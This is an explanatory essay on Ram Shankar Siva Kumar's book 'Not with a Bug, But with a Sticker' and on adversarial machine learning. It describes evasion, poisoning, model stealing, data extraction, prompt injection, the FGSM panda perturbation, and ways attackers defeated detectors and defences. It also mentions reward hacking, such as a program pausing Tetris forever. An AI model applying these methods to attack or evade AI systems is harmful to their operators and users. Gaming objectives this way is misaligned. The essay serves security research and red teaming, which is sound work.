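# Ram Shankar Siva Kumar on AI Security and the Book Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker

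## Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, his book and what counts as an attack on AI

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar is a Microsoft researcher who studies how people can attack machine learning systems, which learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. He founded the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems as an adversary would to find their failures before others do. Since 2018 he has also written on the law and politics of such attacks. His best-known work is *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker*, a 2023 book for general readers that he wrote with Hyrum Anderson.

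Ram Shankar Siva Kumar calls himself a "Data Cowboy" and still used that title in July 2026, in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, a post on Microsoft's security blog. NACD's speaker profile, *Ram Shankar Siva Kumar*, lists his title as Partner Research Director. He is also an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, which says he works there on how to assess the safety of machine learning systems and on the policy, political and legal consequences of AI safety.

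Anderson holds a doctorate in electrical engineering and directed security research at two American national laboratories before he joined Microsoft. By the time the book appeared, he had moved to Robust Intelligence, a company that sells protection for AI systems and that Cisco later bought. Both authors therefore earned their living from the problem the book describes. Accounts differ on which of them founded the red team. Cisco's *Hyrum Anderson*, a staff profile, credits Anderson. But in Afternoon Cyber Tea's *AI* (2023), a podcast interview with both men, Siva Kumar recalled putting the team together in 2019 and Anderson said he joined him in the work, so the founder was probably Siva Kumar.

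### The book

Wiley published the book in May 2023, with a foreword by the security technologist Bruce Schneier. Siva Kumar called it his "pandemic sourdough", and Anderson pointed out that they wrote it before ChatGPT became well known. The publisher's description on O'Reilly's page for *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* mentions hundreds of interviews with academics, policy makers, business leaders and national security experts. Siva Kumar intended the book for security professionals who know little about machine learning and machine learning people who know nothing about security.

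The first chapter opens in a Seattle park, where the researcher Ivan Evtimov holds up a stop sign with two odd stickers on it. It then describes how fast organisations adopt AI and how readily people overtrust it. It also introduces the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the United States Congress set up in 2018, and takes up the commission's warnings about undefended AI. The second chapter, *Salt, Tape, and Split-Second Phantoms*, collects crude ways of making AI fail. In one example, a driving system built by the artist James Bridle entered two circles of table salt and could not get out. The third, *Subtle, Specific, and Ever-Present*, covers changes too small for a person to notice, including the famous example of a panda photograph that a model classifies as a gibbon.

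Chapter four, *Here's Something I Found on the Web*, is about data. It begins with a teenager's TikTok video that sent crowds of young women to a paid-survey site and skewed several academics' results, then turns to people who corrupt data deliberately. In chapter five, *Can You Keep a Secret?*, the authors respond to Elon Musk's remark that defence is easy by explaining why it is hard. Chapter six, which has headings in pirate dialect, covers economics and law. According to Curtis McHale's page-by-page reading notes on the book, the chapter's main points are that companies gain more from new features than from security, that nobody has a repeatable test of a model's security, and that people subjected to AI have little say in the rules. The last chapter, *The Big One*, begins with a group of hackers who told the US Senate that they could make the internet unusable in half an hour, then discusses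 the wait for a comparable disaster in AI.

McHale also complained about the references, which readers need to check the book's claims. They are on a website rather than in the book, the printed address did not work when he tried it, and the list does not match sources to pages or statements.

### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone can deliberately make a machine learning system fail, copy it or extract secrets from it, and how to prevent this. In *AI SECURITY*, an excerpt adapted from the book's first chapter, Siva Kumar and Anderson distinguish these attacks on AI from what they call offensive AI, in which the attacker uses AI as a weapon against someone else, for example by making a deepfake video. They suspect that most readers have heard more about deepfakes, although attacks on AI are the older threat.

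In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained model misreads it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The attack works because a model relies on statistical cues learned from its training examples, which may not be the cues a person would use. An attacker who finds out which cues affect the answer can alter only those. The excerpt gives the example of a fraudster's cheque that appears to be for $900, but which the victim's automated bank teller reads as $100 and pays out accordingly.

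Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that the model later behaves wrongly in a way the attacker has chosen. Siva Kumar and Anderson imagine someone tampering with public pictures on the internet that a company uses to train a face-recognition lock, so that the lock opens for anyone with a panda sticker on their forehead. Corrupting a small share of the data can be enough. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment on a model that sets doses of the blood thinner warfarin. When 8 percent of the training data was malicious, the dose for half of the patients changed by about 75 percent.

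Model stealing requires only access to a model's answers, which the owner cannot simply withhold because customers pay for them. The thief sends the model many chosen queries, records the answers and trains a copy on both. In the excerpt, a company spends millions of dollars on a proprietary system and a competitor replicates it for $2,000. The 2019 paper includes a documented case in which researchers recovered a credit-risk model from the online service BigML with 1,150 queries in ten minutes.

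Attackers can also extract private training data by querying a model. Models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and in the excerpt an eavesdropper questions a medical diagnosis assistant until he can reconstruct details about a patient whose record the developers had discarded after training. *Failure Modes* distinguishes membership inference, which establishes whether a particular record was in the training data, from model inversion, which recovers the hidden features. In one model inversion experiment, researchers rebuilt people's faces from their names and access to the model, well enough for paid workers to pick the person out of a line-up with 95 percent accuracy.

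Language models brought another type of attack, prompt injection, which the excerpt does not cover. It uses text to make a model act against its operator's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types the text, and indirect if the attacker hides it in a web page or file that the model will read. By October 2023, Anderson was saying that the people he talked to worried most about prompt injection and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break out of its intended purpose).

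Siva Kumar and Anderson write that researchers, sometimes including themselves, have demonstrated every scenario in the excerpt, or one very much like it, on commercial models in use. This is good evidence that the attacks work, but it doesn't show that criminals have used them, and the cheque and the panda sticker are best read as illustrations.

### Intentional and unintentional failure

*Failure Modes* lists eleven kinds of attack and records whether the attacker breaks a technical rule of access or authorisation in each. In seven of them, including evasion, poisoning, model stealing and both ways of extracting training data, the attacker breaks no such rule and submits a picture or a question just as any customer would. In ordinary hacking, the break-in usually distinguishes an attacker from a legitimate user, but here the only difference is often what the person is trying to achieve,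 so the definitions have to rest on purpose.

Siva Kumar and his co-authors distinguished intentional from unintentional failures in that 2019 paper. In an intentional failure, an active adversary tries to subvert the system to get a wrong classification, infer private training data or steal the algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Beside the eleven attacks, they list six unintentional failures, such as reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training. Other researchers had already catalogued each kind separately. The paper brought both together in a single vocabulary for engineers, lawyers and policy makers. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*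 (2021) uses the same division and cites the paper for it.

In the book, an unintentional failure is one that nobody deliberately provokes. The serious example comes from the US Air Force, which trained an experimental system to detect surface-to-surface missiles. The system scored 90 percent at first, but perhaps 25 percent in field testing. It had learned to detect only missiles flying at an oblique angle, and its accuracy fell sharply on vertical ones. The Air Force never deployed it.

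This case fits the definition less neatly than it seems. The authors, like the 2019 paper, describe an outcome that is formally correct. That suits their lighter example, a program that learned to pause Tetris forever because a paused game cannot be lost. The missile detector's answers were not correct in any sense, and the case counts as unintentional only because nobody provoked the errors.

The same weakness can lead to either an intentional or an accidental failure, because the distinction applies to events rather than weaknesses. If an enemy had learned of the detector's blind spot and launched at the angle it missed, the flaw would have been the same but the failure would have been intentional. The practical difference is in the odds of failure. A tester can estimate how often a system will fail by accident by sampling ordinary conditions and taking an average. That average is little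 reassurance against an adversary, who looks for the worst case and then repeats it.

### Who counts as an adversary

If purpose makes something an attack, it matters whose purposes count. Siva Kumar and Anderson trace "adversary" to the Latin *adversus*, which they define as someone who "turns against", in this case against the assumptions and purposes of the system's designers. By their definition, anyone who opposes those assumptions or challenges the norms on which the model rests is an adversary, even if that person doesn't fit the hacker stereotype and uses no mathematics.

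They offer three main cases. In 2021 the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group that Joy Buolamwini founded, held a workshop called "Drag Vs AI", where participants put on exaggerated make-up until a face-recognition system misidentified them. Such systems cope with ordinary make-up, which their designers expected. Job applicants, in the early days of automated CV screening, padded their CVs with keywords in white type that a scanner would pick up and a recruiter would not see. (Text that only the machine notices is also how much indirect prompt injection works.)

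The last case is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and designed to sound like a teenager. Tay kept training on the tweets it received. Microsoft had foreseen abuse and taught it to ignore offensive conversations, but only in individual dialogues. Pranksters from Reddit and 4Chan worked together, noticed that the bot reused language from earlier exchanges and flooded it with racist tweets, which it began to imitate. Microsoft withdrew it within 16 hours. *Failure Modes* had already listed the episode as a poisoning attack.

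Tay is the best example of why a wide definition is useful. The crowd broke the system for fun, with no money to gain and no state involved. A security team that had listed only criminals and spies as possible attackers would have left them out.

Defining an attack without judging who is good also has a moral advantage, because it leaves room for people who are right to resist an AI system. Siva Kumar and others had worked this out earlier in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020), which observes that a face-recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber. Calling everyone who resists such a system an attacker hides the possibility that the resister is in the right. For instance, membership inference could show someone that a company had used their photograph and help them decide whether they can sue. A defence that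 stops a thief from making such a query would also stop this person.

The field at large has been slower to do so. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021), again including Siva Kumar, read the 88 broader impact statements that accompanied papers on adversarial machine learning at NeurIPS 2020, a leading AI conference. They judged that 62 treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the system was for, and that 38 assumed attackers are bad and defenders good. Another 8 rejected the assumption about attackers and defenders, and 42 took no position on it. They conclude that most of these researchers hold both assumptions. The counts support this conclusion for robustness, but they support it for attackers only if the 42 statements that took no position are set aside. The four people making the argument also sorted the statements themselves.

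The wording of the definition is a bigger problem because, taken literally, it does not require intent. A drag performer who passes a camera on the way to a show challenges the same norm as the workshop's participants, without thinking about the camera. A vertical missile on a test range also upsets the designers' assumptions. If whoever is responsible for such things is an adversary, intentional failure includes much of unintentional failure, and the earlier distinction no longer separates them. The next example after Tay has this problem. Meta's BlenderBot 3, released in 2022, was soon repeating election conspiracies and antisemitic claims, but the authors describe no one who set out to corrupt it, so readers cannot tell from their account whether the failure was intentional or unintentional.

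The 2019 definition, which defines attacks by their goals, avoids this, and it is not clear what the broader one adds. The workshop's participants wanted a wrong identification, the applicant wants a better ranking than the CV would earn, and the crowd wanted to corrupt Tay. All of them meet the narrower test. It covers protesters and pranksters because it doesn't specify a motive, and including them doesn't require any reference to the designers' assumptions. Schneier's definition of hacking is similar. *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems* (2021) reports it as exploiting a system by following its rules while subverting its intent, which covers tax loopholes as well as computers. Because this definition describes an act, it leaves less temptation to sort people into friends and enemies.

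That temptation is real because most readers don't see "adversary" as a neutral word. The same excerpt applies it to people in drag make-up, the Chinese army, and a Facebook group that promoted the drug ivermectin under names like "Moo juice" to get past the site's filters. One response is to give well-meant attacks their own label, as *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) does for any attack "motivated by legitimate human rights or humanitarian social good". But someone then has to decide which motives are legitimate, and the ivermectin group would surely have claimed the label.

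Defining an adversary without regard to motive is right for an engineer listing what could go wrong, because the make-up, the hidden keywords and the flood of tweets all belong on the list. But the engineer can't use that definition to decide whether to build a defence against each of them, because that depends on what the system is for and whom it harms.

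## The book's argument that AI systems are easy to attack and hard to defend

The book argues that organisations relying on AI should expect attacks on it and start protecting it now. In the excerpt from their first chapter, Siva Kumar and Anderson say attacks are almost inevitable because attackers are likely to find a weakness in an AI system and motivated adversaries are willing to exploit it. Other parts of the book add that people trust AI more than its performance warrants, so its failures do damage, and that known defences fail. The case for acting now needs all four premises, because protection could wait if nobody relied on AI or wanted to exploit its weaknesses.

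### Overtrust

Much of the evidence for overtrust concerns bad products. The excerpt quotes a study of AI tools for diagnosing COVID, which found that researchers in a hurry often relaxed their standards for safe and validated algorithms. McHale's notes on the chapter add that none of 415 such tools was fit for clinical use. But an unfit tool is evidence of overtrust only if doctors relied on it, and the excerpt doesn't mention any who did. The Air Force's missile detector is even evidence against overtrust, because the Air Force kept it out of service after the field tests.

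Elon Musk, whose company sells cars with an automated driving system, is a better example. In 2019 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that blocking adversarial examples was "such an easy thing to do".

The excerpt also introduces Jane Pinelis, who led AI testing at the US Defense Department and struggled to interest the Pentagon in defending AI systems. She prefers the term "justified confidence" to "trustworthiness" because confidence can be measured. By her standard, people overtrust a system when they rely on it more than its test results justify. This is probably common, since few organisations test their AI against an adversary.

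### How easily attackers find weaknesses

Some failures take almost no skill to produce. The excerpt describes a record-holding vision system that misidentified 94 percent of images after researchers changed only their hue and colour intensity. In another test, error rates reached 98 percent on unaltered photographs that researchers had chosen because they were confusing.

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment that gave the book its title. The researchers trained two classifiers, programs that name what a picture shows, to recognise road signs. The main one learned the 17 most common signs in an American collection and named 91 percent of test pictures correctly. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a pattern of black and white stickers that would make this classifier read a stop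 sign as "Speed Limit 45". The same pattern had to work in photographs of the sign taken from different distances and angles and in different light. It also had to be printable and pass for graffiti. They printed the pattern and stuck it on a real stop sign.

They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the classifier read it as the speed limit sign every time. They then mounted a smartphone on a car, drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour and tested every tenth frame of the video. The attack succeeded in 84.8 percent of these frames. When the sign was unaltered, the classifier read it correctly in every frame tested. Stickers designed for the second classifier, which had learned mostly German signs, succeeded in 80 percent of the photographs and 87.5 percent of the video frames.

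The task was easier than attacking a car. The researchers had built the classifiers and knew everything about them. They also cropped every picture by hand. When they made the cropping partly random, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer only 70 percent of the time on the first classifier and 60 percent on the second, though both still misread the sign at least 90 percent of the time.

A car must also find the sign in a street scene before it can read it, and it does this with a different kind of model called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) made this objection within months. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, agrees that the signs were not then a danger to detectors, which self-driving cars use more often than classifiers. But detectors have weaknesses too, and Eykholt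 and colleagues report that an improved version of their method fooled one. The book's third chapter, which O'Reilly previews, overstates the result when it describes an attack that "fooled AI systems in autonomous vehicles", because the experiment did not involve an autonomous vehicle.

The panda image shows how small an effective change can be. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet recognised as a panda. They moved each colour value up or down by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and GoogLeNet then called the picture a gibbon. A person sees no difference. They calculated the change with this formula:

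η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y is the correct answer, θ is the model's learned settings and J measures the model's error. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, shows how raising or lowering each colour value changes the error. The formula keeps only the direction of each change and moves every value by the same small amount, ε, which was 0.007 for the panda.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the small shifts add up because neural networks rely heavily on weighted sums. If a sum has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, moving every input by ε in the harmful direction changes the sum by εmn. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, so shifts of 0.007 can change the sum by about a thousand times the average weight. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its increases and decreases cancel out.

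An attacker needs the model's internals to calculate the gradient, but can sometimes attack without them. Different models often misread the same altered picture, so an attacker can prepare it on one model and use it against another, though this is less reliable. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) cites tests in realistic settings where attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for attackers with full knowledge.

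Attackers can also work by trial and error. David Evans, a computer security professor at the University of Virginia whom the book consults, gave examples in a talk, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018). In one test, an outsider needed about 60,000 queries on average to find a successful change to a small picture, and for some pictures 256,000 were not enough. Malicious PDF files were much easier to disguise. His group's program altered the files at random and kept the versions that still did harm but that a detector rated as less suspicious. One simple insertion was enough to disguise 162 of 500 files. Anyone who has the model can find weaknesses easily, but for outsiders the difficulty varies greatly from system to system.

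### The comparison of odds

Siva Kumar and Anderson use Evans's work to compare AI with ordinary computer security. Evans told them that the protection on an operating system is acceptable only if an attack has less than a 1 in 400 million chance of success. They write that roughly half of all attacks succeed against AI models hardened with the best available techniques. That rate is 200 million times the limit for operating systems, so they ask whether we really tolerate that much less robustness in AI.

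The excerpt gives no reference for the 400 million, and a published version of Evans's comparison has different numbers. *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, a 2019 talk by Carlini that credits Evans, gives the standard for operating systems and similar software as 2⁻³², or about 1 in 4.3 billion. Such a system counts as broken at 2⁻²⁰, or about 1 in a million. The standard for machine learning is 2⁻¹, or one half, and a model counts as broken only when every attack succeeds. The machine learning standard is therefore about two billion times looser than the software standard, and about half a million times looser than the threshold at which software counts as broken.

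A bigger problem is that the figures measure different things. In *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, Evans (2017) presented an earlier version of the table with the column headed "Random guessing attack success probability". For an operating system, this is the chance that a blind guess gets past a protection. But intruders usually look for a programming mistake instead of guessing, and once they find one, those odds no longer matter. The figure for AI instead comes from experts who study a model and calculate the most damaging change. AI would look far safer if tested by blind guessing, since random noise barely affects a classifier.

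Testing AI against a skilled attacker is still the right approach. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that if a system fails once in a billion times, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the fault. The mistake is dividing a result from expert attacks by one from blind guesses. A fair comparison would need skilled attackers' success rate against operating systems, which the excerpt does not give.

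The estimate of one half has held up better than the ratio. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers hardened against attack, the top model for CIFAR-100, a standard test with 100 categories of small pictures, dates from 2023. It classifies 75.22 percent of ordinary pictures correctly but only 42.66 percent under attack, so attacks make it misclassify about 43 percent of the pictures it would otherwise get right. The result depends on how much the rules let an attacker change each picture, and Evans called such limits "very unnatural" because real attackers don't have to respect them.

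### Who attacks AI, and how

The excerpt's main example of a motivated attacker is a group of more than 300 Twitter accounts that reporters linked to China in 2021. The accounts posted a video attacking US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo over his support for the Uyghurs. They used the same caption but added a few random characters at the end, which the authors say was enough to evade Twitter's AI spam filter. The example is good evidence of motive but weaker evidence of a flaw particular to AI, because the same trick would defeat any filter that looks for identical messages.

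Siva Kumar and Anderson also cite a 2021 document used by the Chinese army. According to Ryan Fedasiuk of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, it calls data the "Achilles heel" of American military AI and proposes deceiving, manipulating or exhausting the systems that depend on it. An engineering university run by the Chinese army also took part in a contest in attacking AI. The document shows that the army has thought about such attacks, but not that it has carried any out. The contest is weaker evidence, since Siva Kumar and Anderson ran a similar one to train defenders.

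They also suggest that the United States could use the same weakness as a deterrent, because an authoritarian government will gain less from AI weapons, and may not build them, if it expects the United States to make them fail. Andrew Lohn, a colleague of Fedasiuk's, called the ability to hack AI "another valuable arrow" for American national security. He also hypothesized that Russia did not use AI weapons in Ukraine because it knew how easily an enemy could manipulate them.

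The authors say this deterrence "seems to be unfolding already", but their source for the hypothesis is an article from March 2022, less than a month into the invasion. Russia may have had few such weapons ready. Deterrence also requires the other side to believe the threat, and a demonstration that convinced them would also show them what to repair. If no repair is possible, as the book's view of defences implies, American AI weapons are just as exposed. Every army would then have reason to be careful with AI weapons, and the United States would have no particular advantage.

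The main objection to the premise about attackers comes partly from Anderson himself. In his 2021 talk *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, he noted that researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years, yet large gaps remained between their work and what industry needed. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues then argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that real attackers use simple tactics, so security teams have not prioritised defences against sophisticated ones.

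When they presented the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues reported that they had searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They also examined about 9,000 web pages from July 2022 that a security company's phishing detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They looked closely at a small sample of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

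This evidence is limited because an incident database contains only what people notice and report, and a good adversarial example is hard to notice. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it relies on Apruzzese for this and adds no new search. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, based on a survey of 271 practitioners, finds that all six of the most studied types of attack are relevant to AI in industry, but that researchers often assume the attacker has more information than is realistic.

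Siva Kumar has also questioned the evidence for physical attacks. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020), which he co-wrote, reviewed seven studies of hats, clothes and glasses meant to defeat cameras. It left out stop signs because its focus was tests on people. The largest study that gave a number had ten participants, and researchers had tested an "invisibility cloak" and an "invisible mask" on one person each. None of the seven studies discussed consent procedures. This matters because activists had approached several of the review's co-authors about using such techniques in dangerous situations. The book excerpt includes a similar warning. According to a picture caption, a patterned sweater works only in a controlled setting and is generally ineffective against real surveillance.

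Motivated attackers exist, but most known ones use simple tricks. This fits the book's broad definition of an adversary, which includes the pranksters who corrupted Tay as well as experts. The panda and stop sign examples show what an expert could do, but they are poor guides to what a company will probably face.

### Whether defences hold

The fifth chapter begins with Musk's plan for defending a neural network. In the passage that O'Reilly previews, he proposes that the system recognise and exclude any input that looks like an attack. The authors reply that experts agree "unequivocally" that detecting and defending against adversarial examples is hard.

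Evans's group had already tested a similar detector. It compared a model's answer to a picture with its answers to simplified copies, and treated a large difference as a sign of attack. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.2 percent of adversarial examples with a false alarm rate below 4 percent. But attackers who knew about the detector and designed their attacks to evade it succeeded up to 68 percent of the time. Musk's plan has the same weakness, because an attacker who knows what the filter detects can try to avoid it.

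*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine other defences that a leading AI conference had just accepted and got around seven of them. Those seven made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the underlying weakness. The models looked safe because standard attacks failed, but attacks designed for each type of defence still worked.

The other two defences held, so some defences do work. In his 2019 talk, Carlini named only one effective class of defence, adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model as it learns and train it to give the right answer anyway. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, the error rate under their attack fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. That was against a single, simple attack, however, and the RobustBench figures show how vulnerable models remain on harder pictures after years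 of further work.

Research on language models has followed the same course. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection fail against stronger attacks adapted to them. This supports the fifth chapter's claim in the case of language models, which became widespread only after the authors had written most of the book.

Even a partial defence may do more harm than good. Raff and colleagues say that adversarial training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training and usually makes a model less accurate on normal inputs. They calculate that if every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and does no more harm than an ordinary mistake, a model hardened by adversarial training breaks even when its loss of accuracy equals A × p, where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and p is the fraction of inputs that are attacks. If the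 ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the break-even loss is only 0.95 percentage points. They conclude that most companies should not build hardened models.

Their conclusion depends heavily on how much damage they assume a successful attack does compared with an ordinary mistake. If it did 100 times as much, the same calculation would justify giving up almost 48 percentage points of accuracy, before counting the cost of training. Raff and colleagues accept that the difference can be this large in fraud, because a bank can often recover money it lent by mistake but not money that a criminal has moved abroad. On the other hand, they assume that hardening stops attacks almost completely, which overstates how well current defences work.

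They also reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks and concluded that measures outside the model could have reduced the risk in most of them. Companies can limit who can query a model, check a random sample of its answers or sign their training data so nobody can alter it unnoticed. But the review left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the one on Tay, so it doesn't cover the simple attacks that are common in practice.

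Facebook's spam filter is a good example of protection outside the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe its several layers, the first of which block attacks on a large scale before they reach the most advanced models. A spammer has to get past every layer and doesn't find out immediately whether an attempt worked, which makes trial and error slow. The book is right that nobody knows how to make a model fully resistant to attack, but a company can still make attacking the whole system take more effort than it is worth.

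### Reception

The book seems to have few published reviews. McHale accepted its main argument and concluded that AI systems are brittle and their makers' claims inflated. His complaint about the references has some merit for the 1 in 400 million figure, because readers need the source to find out what it measures.

The publisher's description on O'Reilly calls these attacks the "single greatest threat" to AI systems, which goes further than the evidence. To support that claim, the authors would have to compare attacks with the accidental failures they also describe, and their four premises don't include that comparison.

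## Unprepared organisations and the case for red teaming

A company can protect the system around a model only if someone there knows about the attacks and has time to deal with them. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations about the security of their machine learning systems and concluded that most were unprepared. They proposed extending ordinary secure software development to machine learning. One part of that proposal, red teaming, became Siva Kumar's main work.

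### The 2020 interviews

Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees and ten were small or medium-sized. At each organisation, the researchers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, though in some places one person held both roles. Sixteen organisations built their models with standard toolkits such as TensorFlow, ten rented machine learning as a service from a cloud provider, and two built everything from scratch.

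The sample had no startups, and most of the organisations operated in the United States or Europe. By the researchers' count, 22 of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields such as banking, healthcare and government, and ten were cybersecurity firms. Organisations like these ought to be better prepared than most, so the sample probably overstates how prepared industry was.

All 28 organisations considered the security of AI important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it and only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". The researchers treat this as a gap in awareness, but putting phishing and malware first may also have been sensible, given how few sophisticated attacks on AI anyone has recorded.

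The best-known result is less certain than it looks. According to the introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lack the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The findings give 22 of 25, because three government organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. The two figures agree only if those three count as unprepared. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) repeated the higher figure, and Eidson, in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, gave it as 89 percent. Counting only the organisations that said they lacked the tools gives 22 of 28, or 79 percent, which is still a large majority.

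The researchers also asked each organisation which of the eleven attacks in *Failure Modes* would harm it most. Ten chose poisoning, and one of them, a financial technology company, cited Tay as an example of what it feared. Six chose model stealing, four chose model inversion and another four chose a model with a hidden backdoor. Three chose membership inference and two chose digital adversarial examples. Nobody chose adversarial examples in the physical world, the kind in the book's title, perhaps because none of the organisations made cars or drones.

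These answers add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations could choose only one attack. The table of the organisations' fields also adds up to 29, so the researchers may have counted one organisation twice. The error is too small to change the order of the main worries.

Many security analysts assumed the big toolkits had already been tested against attacks, because companies like Google and Facebook had released them. Customers of cloud services likewise expected the provider to supply a robust model. Since 26 of the 28 organisations relied on someone else's toolkit or service, these assumptions explain why hardly any worked on security even though nearly all thought it important.

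*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 12 professionals, modelled on the 2020 study. Poisoning again came first, with five of the eight respondents who had experience of neural networks choosing it as the best description of how someone might attack one. Five of the 12 had encountered security vulnerabilities in their own machine learning projects. Respondents with a security background were more concerned about such attacks, but the researchers found no such link for a machine learning background.

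That last result is weak because 10 of the 12 had worked in machine learning, which left almost nobody to compare them with. The test for work experience gave a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers recruited some participants at a 2023 conference, so the survey can't show whether industry has caught up since.

Kakkad and colleagues then gave 15 students two hacking exercises. In the harder one, the students poisoned a bakery's chatbot until it misidentified one cookie as another product. Afterwards, more of them than before disagreed that machine learning and security are unrelated. But all 15 were volunteers who already liked security, and the study measured their opinions rather than their skills.

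### Extending secure software development

Microsoft developed its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for catching flaws before software reaches customers, after the CodeRed worm exploited a one-line mistake in its web server in 2001. In January 2002, the company stopped developing new software for two months to fix known flaws. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that vulnerabilities fell by 45 percent between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91 percent between two versions of Microsoft's database software. They wanted the same discipline applied to machine learning.

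Researchers who discovered a new attack would register it in a shared catalogue, where security analysts could find it next to ordinary hacking techniques. Developers would run the attacks they feared most against their own system, check that its logs recorded them, and then send the logs to the monitoring software that analysts already use. Serious weaknesses would get a tracking number and a severity score, as ordinary software flaws do, although the researchers who proposed this did not know how to calculate the score for a model.

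Organisations would also need a plan for responding to an attack. Someone has to find out how far the damage has spread, isolate the affected system and decide what evidence to keep, which might include the model file, the training data and the queries.

Repair is the hardest part to carry over to AI. An engineer can usually fix ordinary software by replacing the faulty code, but a model's weakness is rarely in a particular line. Microsoft could withdraw Tay, but a company can't always withdraw a model that is already on its customers' devices. Retraining may not help, since an attack that worked on the old model may also work on the new one. Siva Kumar and colleagues admit they don't know how to confirm that a patched model no longer has the weakness and still works as well as before. The improvement in Windows is therefore a poor guide to what the same process would do for AI. The case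 for logging and response plans is stronger, since an organisation needs them most when it can't remove the weakness.

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, released a catalogue of attacks on machine learning called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 organisations. They laid it out like ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary hacking techniques, so that analysts would not have to learn a new system. They included only attacks they had found to work against commercial systems in use. Microsoft reported from its own experience that attackers combine attacks on models with older methods such as phishing, and that they may steal a model to work out how to evade it.

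In spring 2021 the partners renamed the catalogue ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) has 16 tactics, the goals an attacker pursues at different stages. Fourteen have the same names as tactics in ordinary hacking, such as reconnaissance and exfiltration. The other two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI. The overlap supports Siva Kumar's view that AI security belongs with ordinary security.

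MITRE now also labels each technique "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized". The labels help with a problem raised by the book's examples by showing analysts which attacks exist mainly in research. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the latest phase of work, to which Microsoft contributed, added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, many of them on language models and AI agents. The catalogue is the most successful of the 2020 proposals, though its growth doesn't show how many companies use it.

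### The argument for red teaming

Siva Kumar and colleagues argue for red teaming from the definition of risk. The risk of an attack depends on how much harm it would do and how likely it is, which security teams commonly write as a product:

risk = impact × likelihood

The developers estimate the impact through threat modelling, working out how someone could attack their system and what the damage would be. An independent security team then tries to break the system by any means possible, and its results help to estimate the likelihood. An organisation needs both, because an easy attack that does modest damage may matter more than a disastrous one that nobody can carry out.

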